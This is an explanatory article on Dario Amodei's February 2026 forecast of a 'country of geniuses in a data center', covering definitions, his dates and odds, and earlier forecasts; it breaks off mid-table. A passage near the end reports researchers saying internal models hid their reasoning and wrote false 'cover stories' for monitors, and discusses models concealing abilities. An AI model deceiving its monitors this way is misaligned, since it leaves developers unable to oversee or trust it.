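# Dario Amodei's February 2026 forecast of "a country of geniuses in a data center"

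## The interview and the terms needed to follow it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In an interview released on 13 February 2026, he forecast that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within one to three years, and he was almost certain that it would exist within ten. The phrase is his name for millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

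The interviewer was Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long, technical conversations. He released the 142-minute episode and a full transcript as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026).

### The two speakers

Amodei came to AI from biology. He told the story in his only earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (August 2023). His first AI job was at the Chinese internet company Baidu, on a team trying to build the best speech recognition system it could. He tried simple changes, such as adding layers to the network or training it for longer, and "saw these very consistent patterns" in the results. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same patterns in robotics and in the video game Dota. He later worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to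 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, he left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not focusing enough on safety. He then co-founded Anthropic.

Amodei's career lets him see models before the public does, as few forecasters can, but he also has an interest in the outcome because he sells them. He acknowledged that problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay that introduced the "country of geniuses", where he wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for promoting what one owns. He also does little of the research now. He told Patel that running a company of 2,500 people makes it "pretty hard for me to have concrete research insight", and that what he knows and others don't comes mostly from seeing things inside Anthropic. Much of the evidence he gave in the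 interview comes from there, and outsiders can't easily check it.

Patel's doubts were about the date. "Nobody at this point disagrees we're going to achieve AGI this century," he said, and he asked why Amodei thought it was one year away and not ten. He had practical reasons for asking, since he employs video editors and, after years of trying to hand some of his own text work to language models, still hired people to do it. He had also written an essay on continual learning, in which a model improves lastingly from its own experience on the job. Other podcast hosts had often raised the essay with Amodei.

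The 2023 conversation lasted just under two hours and covered why larger models work better, bioterrorism, computer security, China and how to give AI the right values. Amodei guessed that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour-long conversation. In 2026, Patel acknowledged that Amodei had been right.

The second conversation has seven chapters. The first is about what AI companies are now scaling up. The next two cover the spread of AI through the economy, which both men call diffusion, and whether AI must learn on the job. Amodei gave his dates and odds in those two chapters. Patel then spent two chapters testing the forecast by asking why Anthropic does not buy far more computing power if it believes Amodei's dates, and how AI companies will ever make a profit. The last two chapters cover regulation and the rivalry between the United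 States and China.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly many simple processing units affect one another. "They literally start as random weights," Amodei told Patel. In training, developers give the network examples, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

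The first stage is pre-training, in which developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and train it to predict what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Amodei explained to Patel in 2023 why this simple task teaches the model so much. To predict what follows "two plus two equals", the model needs the answer. If Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck takes it away while she is not looking, predicting the next line of the story requires some grasp of what Mary believes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks.

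In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Tasks that can be checked automatically, unlike writing a novel, are called verifiable tasks. They matter a great deal to the forecast because Amodei is most confident about them.

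RL also takes more work from developers than pre-training does. In 2023 Amodei called next-word prediction "the easiest thing in the world", since the text itself contains the right answers, whereas someone has to design the goal and the scoring for RL. By 2026 a small industry had formed to do this work. It builds RL environments, which are practice settings where a model can learn to use software such as a spreadsheet or an office chat program and receive a score.

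Earlier gains in AI performance came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from the training that follows pre-training and from letting models work longer on each problem. This is why Patel opened by asking what the theory now was. Researchers had published scaling laws for pre-training, which are measured regularities that link a model's performance to the resources that go into it. Patel said that for RL "there's no publicly known scaling law". Amodei replied that Anthropic was seeing the same kind of regularity in RL across a wide variety of tasks.

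### Compute and the context window

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. The word refers to the chips and the infrastructure around them, and sometimes to the number of calculations they perform. Amodei and Patel usually measure it in dollars a year or in the gigawatts of electrical power that data centers draw. Running a finished model is called inference. Because training and inference both need compute, an AI company has to divide its chips between building its next model and serving customers with the current one. It also has to order those chips a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have.

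A context window is the amount of text or other input that a model can take into account at one time. On a given job, a model can use only what training put in its weights and what is in that window, such as the instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. Amodei had in mind a window of a million tokens, which he said "can be days of human learning." Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so what a model picks up from the window is lost afterward unless someone saves it and supplies it again. Patel's main objection to the forecast starts from the example of a person six months into a job, who has usually learned things that nobody wrote down and that no training set contained.

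### What people mean by AGI

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though people use the term loosely. In October 2024, Business Insider quoted OpenAI's definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and found that no company had offered anything more specific.

The standard for what counts as AGI also rises as models improve. In the 2023 interview, Patel said that if someone had told him in 2018 what Claude 2 would be able to do, he would have answered, "Oh, you have AGI." But once Claude 2 existed, he thought it clearly fell short of human level.

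In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes, Amodei called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", which he defines by a list of properties and summarizes as a country of geniuses. He was less strict in conversation, though. He mentioned "AGI or powerful AI" and the country of geniuses together without distinguishing them, and when Patel brought up people who think the capabilities have already arrived, he answered in Patel's terms, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." His own milestone requires skill beyond that of the most capable people, which is much more than many definitions of AGI require, so someone who forecasts AGI for 2030 may be predicting less than he is.

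### "Near the end of the exponential"

The episode's title comes from Amodei's first answer and is easy to misread as a claim that AI progress is about to run out. Patel had asked what had changed most in three years, and Amodei said that the technology had progressed roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. He said models had gone "from smart high school student to smart college student" and were now "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and that they were further along in coding. He was surprised by how few people recognized "how close we are to the end of the exponential".

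In the last chapter, while talking about China, Amodei returned to the word "exponential" and used it more carefully. He told Patel that "the exponential of the underlying technology will continue as it has before" and that the models will "get smarter and smarter, even when they get to" the country of geniuses. But he suggested that the extra intelligence might become less useful, and wondered how much a smarter model matters "after you've already solved human biology".

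The two passages are consistent if the "end" means the top of the human range, beyond which there is no higher level of student or professional. Amodei never defined the phrase, so this is an interpretation, but it is well supported. Patel took the remark as a claim about dates, and Amodei answered with dates. Amodei's essay from the previous month, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), follows the same logic more plainly: "If the exponential continues", AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. On that account, the end arrives only if progress continues.

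The ladder is a simplification, as Amodei knows. In 2023 he told Patel that the human range had turned out to be "pretty broad", and that models enter it at different times for different tasks. The same model can perform at a professional level on one task and at a poor student's level on another. In 2026 he said only that the frontier was "a little bit uneven".

"Exponential" is loose too. Amodei described results in RL as log-linear, which means that a score rises by about the same amount each time training grows by the same factor. He also said that compute was growing about threefold a year. Write S for the score, C for the compute that goes into training and t for time in years:

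If S = a + b log C and C = C₀ × 3ᵗ, then S = (a + b log C₀) + (b log 3) t.

That is a straight line, with the score climbing steadily as the input grows exponentially. Other measures do show exponential growth in the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. So whether ability grows exponentially depends on how it is measured. Amodei said something close to this in 2023, when he observed that practical measures "keep going up relatively linearly" and spoke of "a metaphorical exponential". Linear growth would suffice for the forecast, provided that it is steep enough and the top of the human range is near. The second condition is much harder to establish.

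### Why he spoke when he did

In his complaint about public recognition, Amodei told Patel it was "absolutely wild" that people were still arguing over "the same tired, old hot-button political issues". He had used nearly the same words in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he wrote over the winter break and published on 26 January 2026, eighteen days before the interview came out. In the essay, which he meant "to jolt people awake", he asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a literal country of geniuses appears around 2027. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

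In the interview's chapter on regulation, Amodei argued that legislatures are slow, so the people in them need to feel the urgency early. "That's why I'm sending this message of urgency," he said. He had written the essay for the same reason, and he wanted policymakers, economists and national security professionals to read it "so that they have some hope of acting faster". His argument depended heavily on his forecast dates. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and he said that "10 years is an eternity" given "the timelines we've been talking about". For now he proposed only rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, with narrower and tougher laws to follow if particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, became clear, perhaps later that year.

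Amodei sells AI and wants lawmakers to act quickly, and both give him a reason to favor early dates. But he qualified his forecast in the essay, writing that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine" and assuming only a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", the country of geniuses would probably follow. By then he had decided that disclosure rules were no longer enough, and he called for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models and for government power to block the release of dangerous ones.

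## What a country of geniuses in a data center is

The phrase is shorthand for a list of six properties. Amodei published the list in *Machines of Loving Grace* and copied it into *The Adolescence of Technology* fifteen months later, so the milestone he discussed with Patel already had a written definition. He guessed that the AI would resemble today's language models, but he allowed for a different architecture, different training or several models working together. The list covers only what the system can do:

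1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write "extremely good novels" and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and it does all of this better than the most capable humans.
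3. It completes tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, as a smart employee would, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular work.

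The comparison with Nobel winners refers loosely to the top of a field, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, programming or engineering. The standard for remote work is stricter because it covers everything a person can do at a computer, not just most fields. An AI that outdid every biologist but handled spreadsheets only as well as an average clerk would not meet it.

The geniuses don't have bodies, which makes the milestone easier to reach because engineers don't have to solve robotics first. Amodei told Patel that once models had the necessary skills, they would revolutionize the design and control of robots, and that he would "tack on another year or two" for that.

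AI has already done the first thing Amodei gives as an example. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. This is only one example in one field, and the definition requires much more.

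### How many workers it amounts to

The number of copies and their speed together give a rough size for the country. If N copies each work s times as fast as a person, they do the work of N × s people:

| Copies | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million workers | 100 million workers |
| 5 million | 50 million workers | 500 million workers |
| 10 million | 100 million workers | 1 billion workers |

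A copy can also work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes about 2,000 of them, so running the copies continuously multiplies every figure by about 4.4. Even at the slowest speed, a million copies would then do the work of 44 million people.

Amodei took the speeds from models that existed in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person needs about two minutes to read a 500-word page, so the models read about 60 times faster. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips tend to be faster, and in his experience the two effects had roughly canceled out. But these speeds cover only reading and writing, so they overstate how fast a model works when it has to discard a page and start again.

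In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel winner, and "further" that the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He didn't derive either number. If the factor of ten multiplies the 50 million, as "further" suggests, the country would do the work of 500 million people, about three times the American labor force. It would also need 50 million copies of the model, which is a lot when the definition has only "millions". If the 50 million already includes the speed, five million copies would be enough, which easily fits the definition.

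Amodei offered the number as something to imagine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported it under a headline about "every AI cluster" having the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which makes the thought experiment sound like a literal claim about each cluster.

The factor of ten is modest, given that Amodei wrote in the same sentence that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans". He didn't explain the discount, but waiting would account for it. The definition itself allows that the physical world, or other software, may hold the AI back. Suppose that a tenth of a job consists of waiting for something the AI can't hurry, such as a cell culture or a reply from a colleague. If the AI does the rest 100 times faster than a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

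1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.

If half the job is waiting, the AI finishes it less than twice as fast as a person would. A copy can do other work while it waits, so waiting delays individual projects more than it reduces the country's total output.

The number of workers is a poor guide to results. Amodei rejected the idea that a country of geniuses would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments take time, data can be scarce and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He doubted that even a superintelligence could choose between today's theories of particle physics without more data from accelerators. He was more hopeful about biology, where he estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. He thought that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more, because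 some could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Even in biology, where Amodei thinks intelligence helps a great deal, a tenfold increase is small compared with the tens of millions of geniuses added.

### What Amodei left open

Amodei didn't say how many fields make up "most", or which ones are relevant. The omission matters because models are better at some things than at others. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, he granted that their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, but he thought they were improving evenly enough that this might not matter. He was clearer in his conversation with Patel, where he described "the world in which we don't get there" as one where AI does all the verifiable tasks but doesn't fully master the others, such as writing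 a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. By that description, an AI that excelled only at verifiable tasks wouldn't count, however many fields they covered.

The required level of intelligence also differs between versions. The essays require an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", while Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House required only abilities "matching or exceeding" a winner's. Patel read the weaker wording aloud in the interview, and Amodei accepted it as the description from his essay.

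Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) that tasks taking "hours, days, or weeks" could be measured by how long a person would need or by how long the AI works alone. At the speeds in the definition, a copy would finish a person's 40-hour week in between 24 minutes and four hours. If it worked alone for a full week, day and night, it would do between ten months and eight years of full-time work. Amodei probably means human time, since he described progress after his first essay by citing an estimate from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could do "about four human hours of work" with 50% reliability.

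The list doesn't mention continual learning. Amodei counts learning as part of intelligence, along with reasoning, planning and creativity, but he accepts temporary learning inside a context window. He told Patel that existing methods might be enough to reach the milestone, though he didn't know for sure. He also said the country of geniuses would be able to do the job of Patel's video editors, who learn his tastes over months, so it would need to gain the same knowledge by some method.

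A model could meet the definition without being released to the public. Amodei told Patel that the arrival of powerful AI was only "the starting gun", and wondered how long it would then take to get from an AI that "first exists in the lab" to cures for everyone. The developer also wouldn't have to run millions of copies, as long as it had the computers to do so.

### A version that someone could prove false

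Greenblatt tried to turn the description into a test. He was examining an earlier and firmer prediction than the one Amodei gave Patel. In a blog post about its March 2025 recommendations, Anthropic had written that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. If an AI really fitted Amodei's description, Redwood Research's Greenblatt reasoned, it could take over three kinds of work:

- AI research and development. With little or no human help, AI could advance the field at least about as fast as human researchers would.
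- Scientific research and development that people can do remotely. In most relevant fields, AI could do virtually all of this work for any one company or laboratory, once it had enough background on the project.
- Remote white-collar work. AI could do the vast majority of these jobs.

AI wouldn't have to do all of this everywhere at once, because there might not be enough chips. Still, Greenblatt thought the copies Amodei described could take over a substantial share of remote white-collar work in the United States, perhaps more than a quarter.

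He considers the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, a date he chose by generously reading "early 2027" as the first half of the year. He put the chance of success at only about 6%. AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies, because those companies will automate it as soon as they can. In other industries, AI might have the ability well before anyone gives it the knowledge a particular job requires.

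The test improves on a vague comparison with Nobel winners because it measures whether work gets done. But it depends on Greenblatt's inferences about the prediction, and he asked for corrections if he had misread it. One especially important inference is that the geniuses could run a whole organization without a lot of human help. A million copies of the same genius might lack the variety of outlook found in a large company, in which case they could fill any single job but would need that help to run the whole organization. Greenblatt considered this reading and rejected it because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses". That seems right, though Amodei had also thought about the problem, and suggested that groups of copies might need separate training.

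In the February 2026 interview, Amodei forecast one to three years, which runs to February 2029. He could therefore still be right even if Anthropic's earlier prediction fails by its July 2027 cutoff.

### "We would know it"

Amodei's own test is simpler. He told Patel in the interview that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it". Everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know, he said, though people in rural areas might not. He added that it was "very clear" that "we don't have that now".

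This statement is good evidence about February 2026 because it ran against his commercial interest and he knew Anthropic's unreleased models, though he couldn't see other laboratories' internal work.

The test is weaker as a way of recognizing the milestone later, partly because the effects may lag. Amodei thinks that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the country of geniuses by a year or two, or conceivably five, and that cures would take time to reach everyone. If the biggest effects come years afterward, people in Washington would have to learn of its arrival some other way, such as from a demonstration or an announcement. A company could withhold both, out of caution or to keep a lead over its rivals.

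Greenblatt allowed for that possibility in 2025, but he expected strong public evidence before long, because companies would probably release such a model, or something close to it, and if they didn't, their disclosures might reveal it. The first reason looked weaker a year later. Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for an article published in November 2026. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. Such a gap matters more when progress is fast, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it had become drastically faster since about that summer.

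On the other hand, two dozen people talked to a reporter, and companies that can't stop employees from describing arguments over unreleased models would struggle to hide a country of geniuses for long, at least from Washington. Mills also wrote that internal models had yet to "far surpass human intellect in virtually every field". That is a higher standard than Amodei's, which is being better than a Nobel winner in most fields, so the article doesn't quite settle whether any internal model had reached his milestone.

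The AI might also conceal its abilities from the company that built it, and then Amodei wouldn't know either. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Hiding a level of ability across every test is much harder than hiding the reasoning behind one answer, and nobody in the article reported a model concealing its abilities that broadly. But Amodei's test works only if a model shows its developers what it can do, and by late 2026 some of those developers were no longer sure that models did.

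### Milestones that are easy to mistake for it

AGI requires less skill than a country of geniuses, and it doesn't require millions of copies or great speed. A single system that did any office job as well as an ordinary employee, at the same pace and cost, would be AGI by many definitions but would fall far short of a country of geniuses.

Automated software engineering is easier to confuse with the country of geniuses, because Amodei gives the two similar dates. He told Patel that within a year or two models might go well beyond writing all the code and do the whole job "end-to-end", including setting technical direction. Patel answered that this sounded "AGI-complete", meaning that only a general intelligence could do it. If he is right, the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Amodei called software engineering "a whole sphere of human activity", but his definition lists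 programming as only one of several fields, including biology and writing. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that powerful AI would come more than a year after fully automated engineering at AI companies, and that the gap might be as long as four years.

AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars before or after the country of geniuses arrives. Amodei believes that AI could earn that much without continual learning, even if remaining gaps kept it short of the country of geniuses. He also described a slower scenario in which the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is still in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. He expects a similar delay for jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one to two years away, but that the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs would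 take one to five years.

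## The dates and odds Amodei gave

Amodei made two forecasts about the country of geniuses, about half an hour apart. He was confident that it would arrive within ten years, and much less confident that it would arrive within one to three. When Patel asked why he expected AGI in one year and not ten, Amodei said he could make a stronger claim or a weaker one, and he started with the weaker, which allowed ten years. He gave the shorter dates only when Patel asked what year an AI that had worked for Patel for six months would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience.

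These are his statements about the date, in order, with windows counted from the interview's release in February 2026:

| What Amodei said | Odds or strength | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 90%, with perhaps 95% as the ceiling | February 2036 |
| By 2035 | "crazy" to say it won't happen | End of 2035 |
| Within ten years, again | "99%, 95%" | February 2036 |
| One to two years, "maybe more like one to three" | "more like a 50/50 thing" | February 2028 or February 2029 |
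| Within "a few years" | "very high conviction" | Not stated |
| Within "a year or two" | "a hunch" | February 2028 |
| In one to two years | "could" | February 2028 |
| 2026, "maybe 2027" (recalling his 2024 essay) | A hunch, perhaps off by "a year or two" | End of 2027, or of 2029 if he is two years off |
| Mid-2028 instead of mid-2027 | None; an example of a costly delay | Mid-2028 |
| 2028, in a slow case | None | End of 2028 |

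Taken literally, "one to three years" begins in February 2027. But Amodei's hunch about 2026 or 2027 includes earlier dates, so he probably wouldn't consider the forecast wrong if the "country of geniuses" arrived before then.

### The missing 10%

Amodei split the 10% chance of failure in half. The first 5% was for shocks from outside the research. His examples were turmoil inside several AI companies and an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the factories that make advanced chips. He called this uncertainty "irreducible", which is why he capped the odds of success at about 95%.

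The other 5% was for tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He was "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to those as well, because he already saw skills carry over from tasks that can be checked. Any doubt he had about the technology over ten years was about these hard-to-verify tasks. The two risks add up to 10%, and the total is almost the same if they are independent (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10).

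If shocks and unverifiable tasks account for the full 10%, Amodei gave no chance to progress that is merely slow, where no shock occurs and the methods work on every kind of task, but the remaining work still takes 15 years.

The first 5% also covers only shocks big enough to delay AI by ten years. A blockade of Taiwan that cut the supply of chips for two years would hardly affect a forecast for 2036, but it could easily push an arrival in 2028 past February 2029. Smaller shocks are presumably more likely than large ones, so the risk from outside shocks to the short forecast, for which Amodei gave no figure, should be higher than 5%.

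He also didn't list a voluntary delay by AI companies. By September 2026 he wanted one, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called for slowing down but still rejected a pause. A two-year delay would move an arrival in 2028 to 2030, outside even the longer window.

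Half an hour after he suggested a ceiling of 95%, Amodei said "99%, 95%". A 99% forecast leaves a 1% chance for everything that could go wrong, including an invasion of Taiwan, which is a tenth of what a 90% forecast leaves. The 90% deserves more weight because he explained where it came from, while the 99% was a passing remark that he lowered as he made it.

### What "50/50" could mean

The simplest reading is that Amodei saw a 50% chance of arrival within the window and a 50% chance of arrival later or never. The median arrival date is then the end of the window, which is February 2028 for the shorter window and February 2029 for the longer one. His previous remark to Patel supports this reading. He said he had "a strong view—99%, 95%—that all this will happen in 10years", where the percentages are clearly the chance of arrival within the period. He then phrased his hunch the same way.

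The 50/50 could also be the chance that the belief behind his hunch is right, perhaps that existing training methods are enough and will keep improving AI at the present rate. If so, powerful AI very probably arrives within the window. Otherwise, it could arrive at almost any time. Amodei used the phrase in this sense earlier in the conversation, when he said that in 2019 it was "a 50/50 thing" whether the scaling he thought he saw would lead anywhere. He also made the date conditional in *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he expected powerful AI soon if progress continued as before.

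Both readings can give the same odds for the window. Suppose that arrival by February 2029 has a 90% chance if the hunch is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The readings differ in what Amodei should think if that date passes with no country of geniuses. If 50/50 meant a steady chance of arrival, the chance for the next three years would again be 50%. If it meant his confidence in the hunch, that confidence should fall from 50% to 10%, and he should expect a much longer wait.

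Amodei didn't say which he meant. The first reading fits his sentence better and is easier to check, because checking it only requires knowing the date.

### Whether the numbers fit together

A simple calculation can test whether even odds within two or three years are consistent with 90% within ten. Suppose that in every year the country of geniuses has the same chance p of arriving, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. If the median is m years, then (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.5, and so

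chance of arrival within t years = 1 − 0.5^(t/m).

| Years from February 2026 | Two-year median | Three-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% |

With a three-year median, the ten-year chance is 1 − 0.5^(10/3), or about 90%, which is Amodei's number. With a two-year median, it is about 97%, higher than the ceiling he suggested. The shorter hunch fits his 90% only if he also allows about a 7% chance that the whole approach stalls for a decade, which gives 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90.

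The close match with the three-year median is partly coincidence. That version assumes a steady yearly chance, so the missing 10% is just the chance of ten unlucky years in a row, leaving nothing for Taiwan or unverifiable tasks. The shorter hunch with a possible stall is closer to Amodei's own explanation, because he gave about 10% to those two things blocking progress for ten years. A 10% chance of a stall lowers the ten-year figure to 87%, which is close enough to 90% for numbers given in conversation.

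A constant yearly chance is also unrealistic. Amodei describes fairly steady progress toward a high level of ability, so the chance of reaching it should start low and rise as models get close. A rising chance would better fit his "very high conviction" that AI will get there within a few years. In the calculation with a three-year median, the chance of arrival within five years is only 69%, which few people would call very high conviction. Amodei must think any delay would be short, and he told Patel he had "pretty strong confidence that it won't be off by much".

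Suppose "very high conviction" means 90% and "a few years" means five. Amodei would then give a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" by 2031 and the same chance by 2036, so the second five years would add nothing to the odds. On this reading, either it arrives fairly soon or something has blocked it. That is a bolder view than "90% within ten years" suggests, since someone could agree with the ten-year figure and still expect it in 2034.

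The slow case is harder to fit with even odds. Amodei described it to show how late the revenue could come, but the country of geniuses still arrives inside his one-to-three-year window. If he gives the window even odds, he also gives about even odds that the country of geniuses arrives later than it does in his slow case. He may have been more confident in the window than "50/50" implies, or he may not have been thinking about a late arrival when he made up the example.

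### What would count against the forecast

Amodei gave about even odds that the country of geniuses would arrive by February 2029. If it hasn't arrived by then, that alone will be weak evidence against him, and an arrival on time would be fairly weak evidence for him. How much either result should change anyone's mind depends on what other people predicted.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced two researchers with similar odds to compare. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would speed up explosively and produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Their event is not quite Amodei's milestone, but the numbers are useful. Take one forecaster at 50% and another at 20%, and suppose that a reader trusts them equally at first. If the event doesn't happen, the reader's trust in the lower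 forecaster should rise from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%.

If it does happen, trust in the forecaster who gave the higher odds should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71%. Neither result would come close to settling the argument. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their odds weren't hugely different and that the world needed a plan either way.

Amodei took a bigger risk with the ten-year forecast. If it fails, someone who gave even odds will have put five times as much probability on the true outcome as he did at 90%, and 50 times as much as he did at 99%. Nobody can make that comparison until 2036. His "very high conviction" about a few years should be testable sooner. He never said how many years he meant, but that conviction would be hard to defend if there were still no country of geniuses in 2031.

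If the forecast fails, the reason would be more informative than the failure itself. A delay caused by a war over Taiwan would not count against Amodei's argument about the technology. If AI in 2029 could do every task with a checkable answer but still wrote poor novels, he should have put the chance of failure on tasks without checkable answers much higher than 5%. The worst result for his argument would be if models still couldn't do a software engineer's whole job in February 2028, because he told Patel he expected them to do so within one or two years, and the only exception he made was for outside shocks.

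### How "one to two years" lost its odds

News reports tended to repeat Amodei's time frame without his odds. The day after the interview came out, Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quoted his belief that "we could have models that are a country of geniuses" in one to two years. The quotation is accurate and keeps the "could", but the article, which was mainly about spending, mentions neither the 50/50 odds nor the ten-year forecast. The headline of an investor newsletter, The VC Corner's *Dario Amodei Says AGI Is 1-3 Years Away. Here's His Full Breakdown*, also left out the odds and replaced "a country of geniuses" with "AGI".

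Some press coverage of Amodei's January essay also dropped his hedge. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be "considerably further out". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief that within a year or two" the world would face it. Kahn, the AI editor at Fortune, reported that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and thought that this might be Amodei's most explicit prediction yet. It was explicit only because Kahn left out the possibility of a longer wait. Another Fortune article (2026) kept the hedge, saying that such systems "may materialize as soon as" the next one to two years.

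A headline of "one to two years" omits the roughly 50% chance Amodei gave that the "country of geniuses" would take longer to arrive. If it hasn't arrived by February 2028, readers who took the headline as a firm prediction will decide he was wrong, even though he considered that outcome about as likely as not. The headline also omits his ten-year forecast, which is the one he was really willing to stand behind.

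Amodei made this mistake easy to make. When Patel summed up his view as "you're predicting that within one to three years", Amodei didn't repeat that the odds were even. He called the short dates a "hunch" several times but gave odds for them only once, shortly before the conversation turned to computing power. The line Ma quoted comes from the remaining hour and a half, in which Amodei gave no percentage for the milestone.

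## His earlier forecasts and how they turned out

Amodei began giving dates for the country of geniuses sixteen months before Patel released the interview. Most of the dates fall in 2026 or 2027, but his hedges vary a lot, so whether he turns out to be wrong depends on which hedge a reader takes seriously.

Amodei first gave a date in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He spent only one sentence on timing because he wanted to write about what happens after powerful AI arrives. A month later he said more about timing on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). His company, Anthropic, began giving dates too in early 2025. It issued a statement after the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. In March, it sent a submission (Anthropic, 2025) to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting advice for a national AI plan, and summarized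 the submission in a blog post.

In January 2026, a moderator at Davos asked Amodei whether he stood by the dates he had forecast, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. He also published *The Adolescence of Technology* that month. After the Patel interview, he spoke at a summit in India (The American Bazaar, 2026), and in June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

No company had announced a country of geniuses by early December 2026, so the last column shows how long each forecast has left:

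| Date and source | Wording | Implied window | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei | "could come as early as 2026", or take "much longer" | 2026 or later | No deadline to miss |
| November 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast | "by 2026 or 2027" if the trend continues; perhaps not "in 100 years" | By the end of 2027 | Open |
| February 2025, Anthropic on Paris | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027", "almost certainly no later than 2030" | By the end of 2027, or of 2030 | Open |
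| March 2025, Anthropic blog | "we expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to mid-2027 | Due now |
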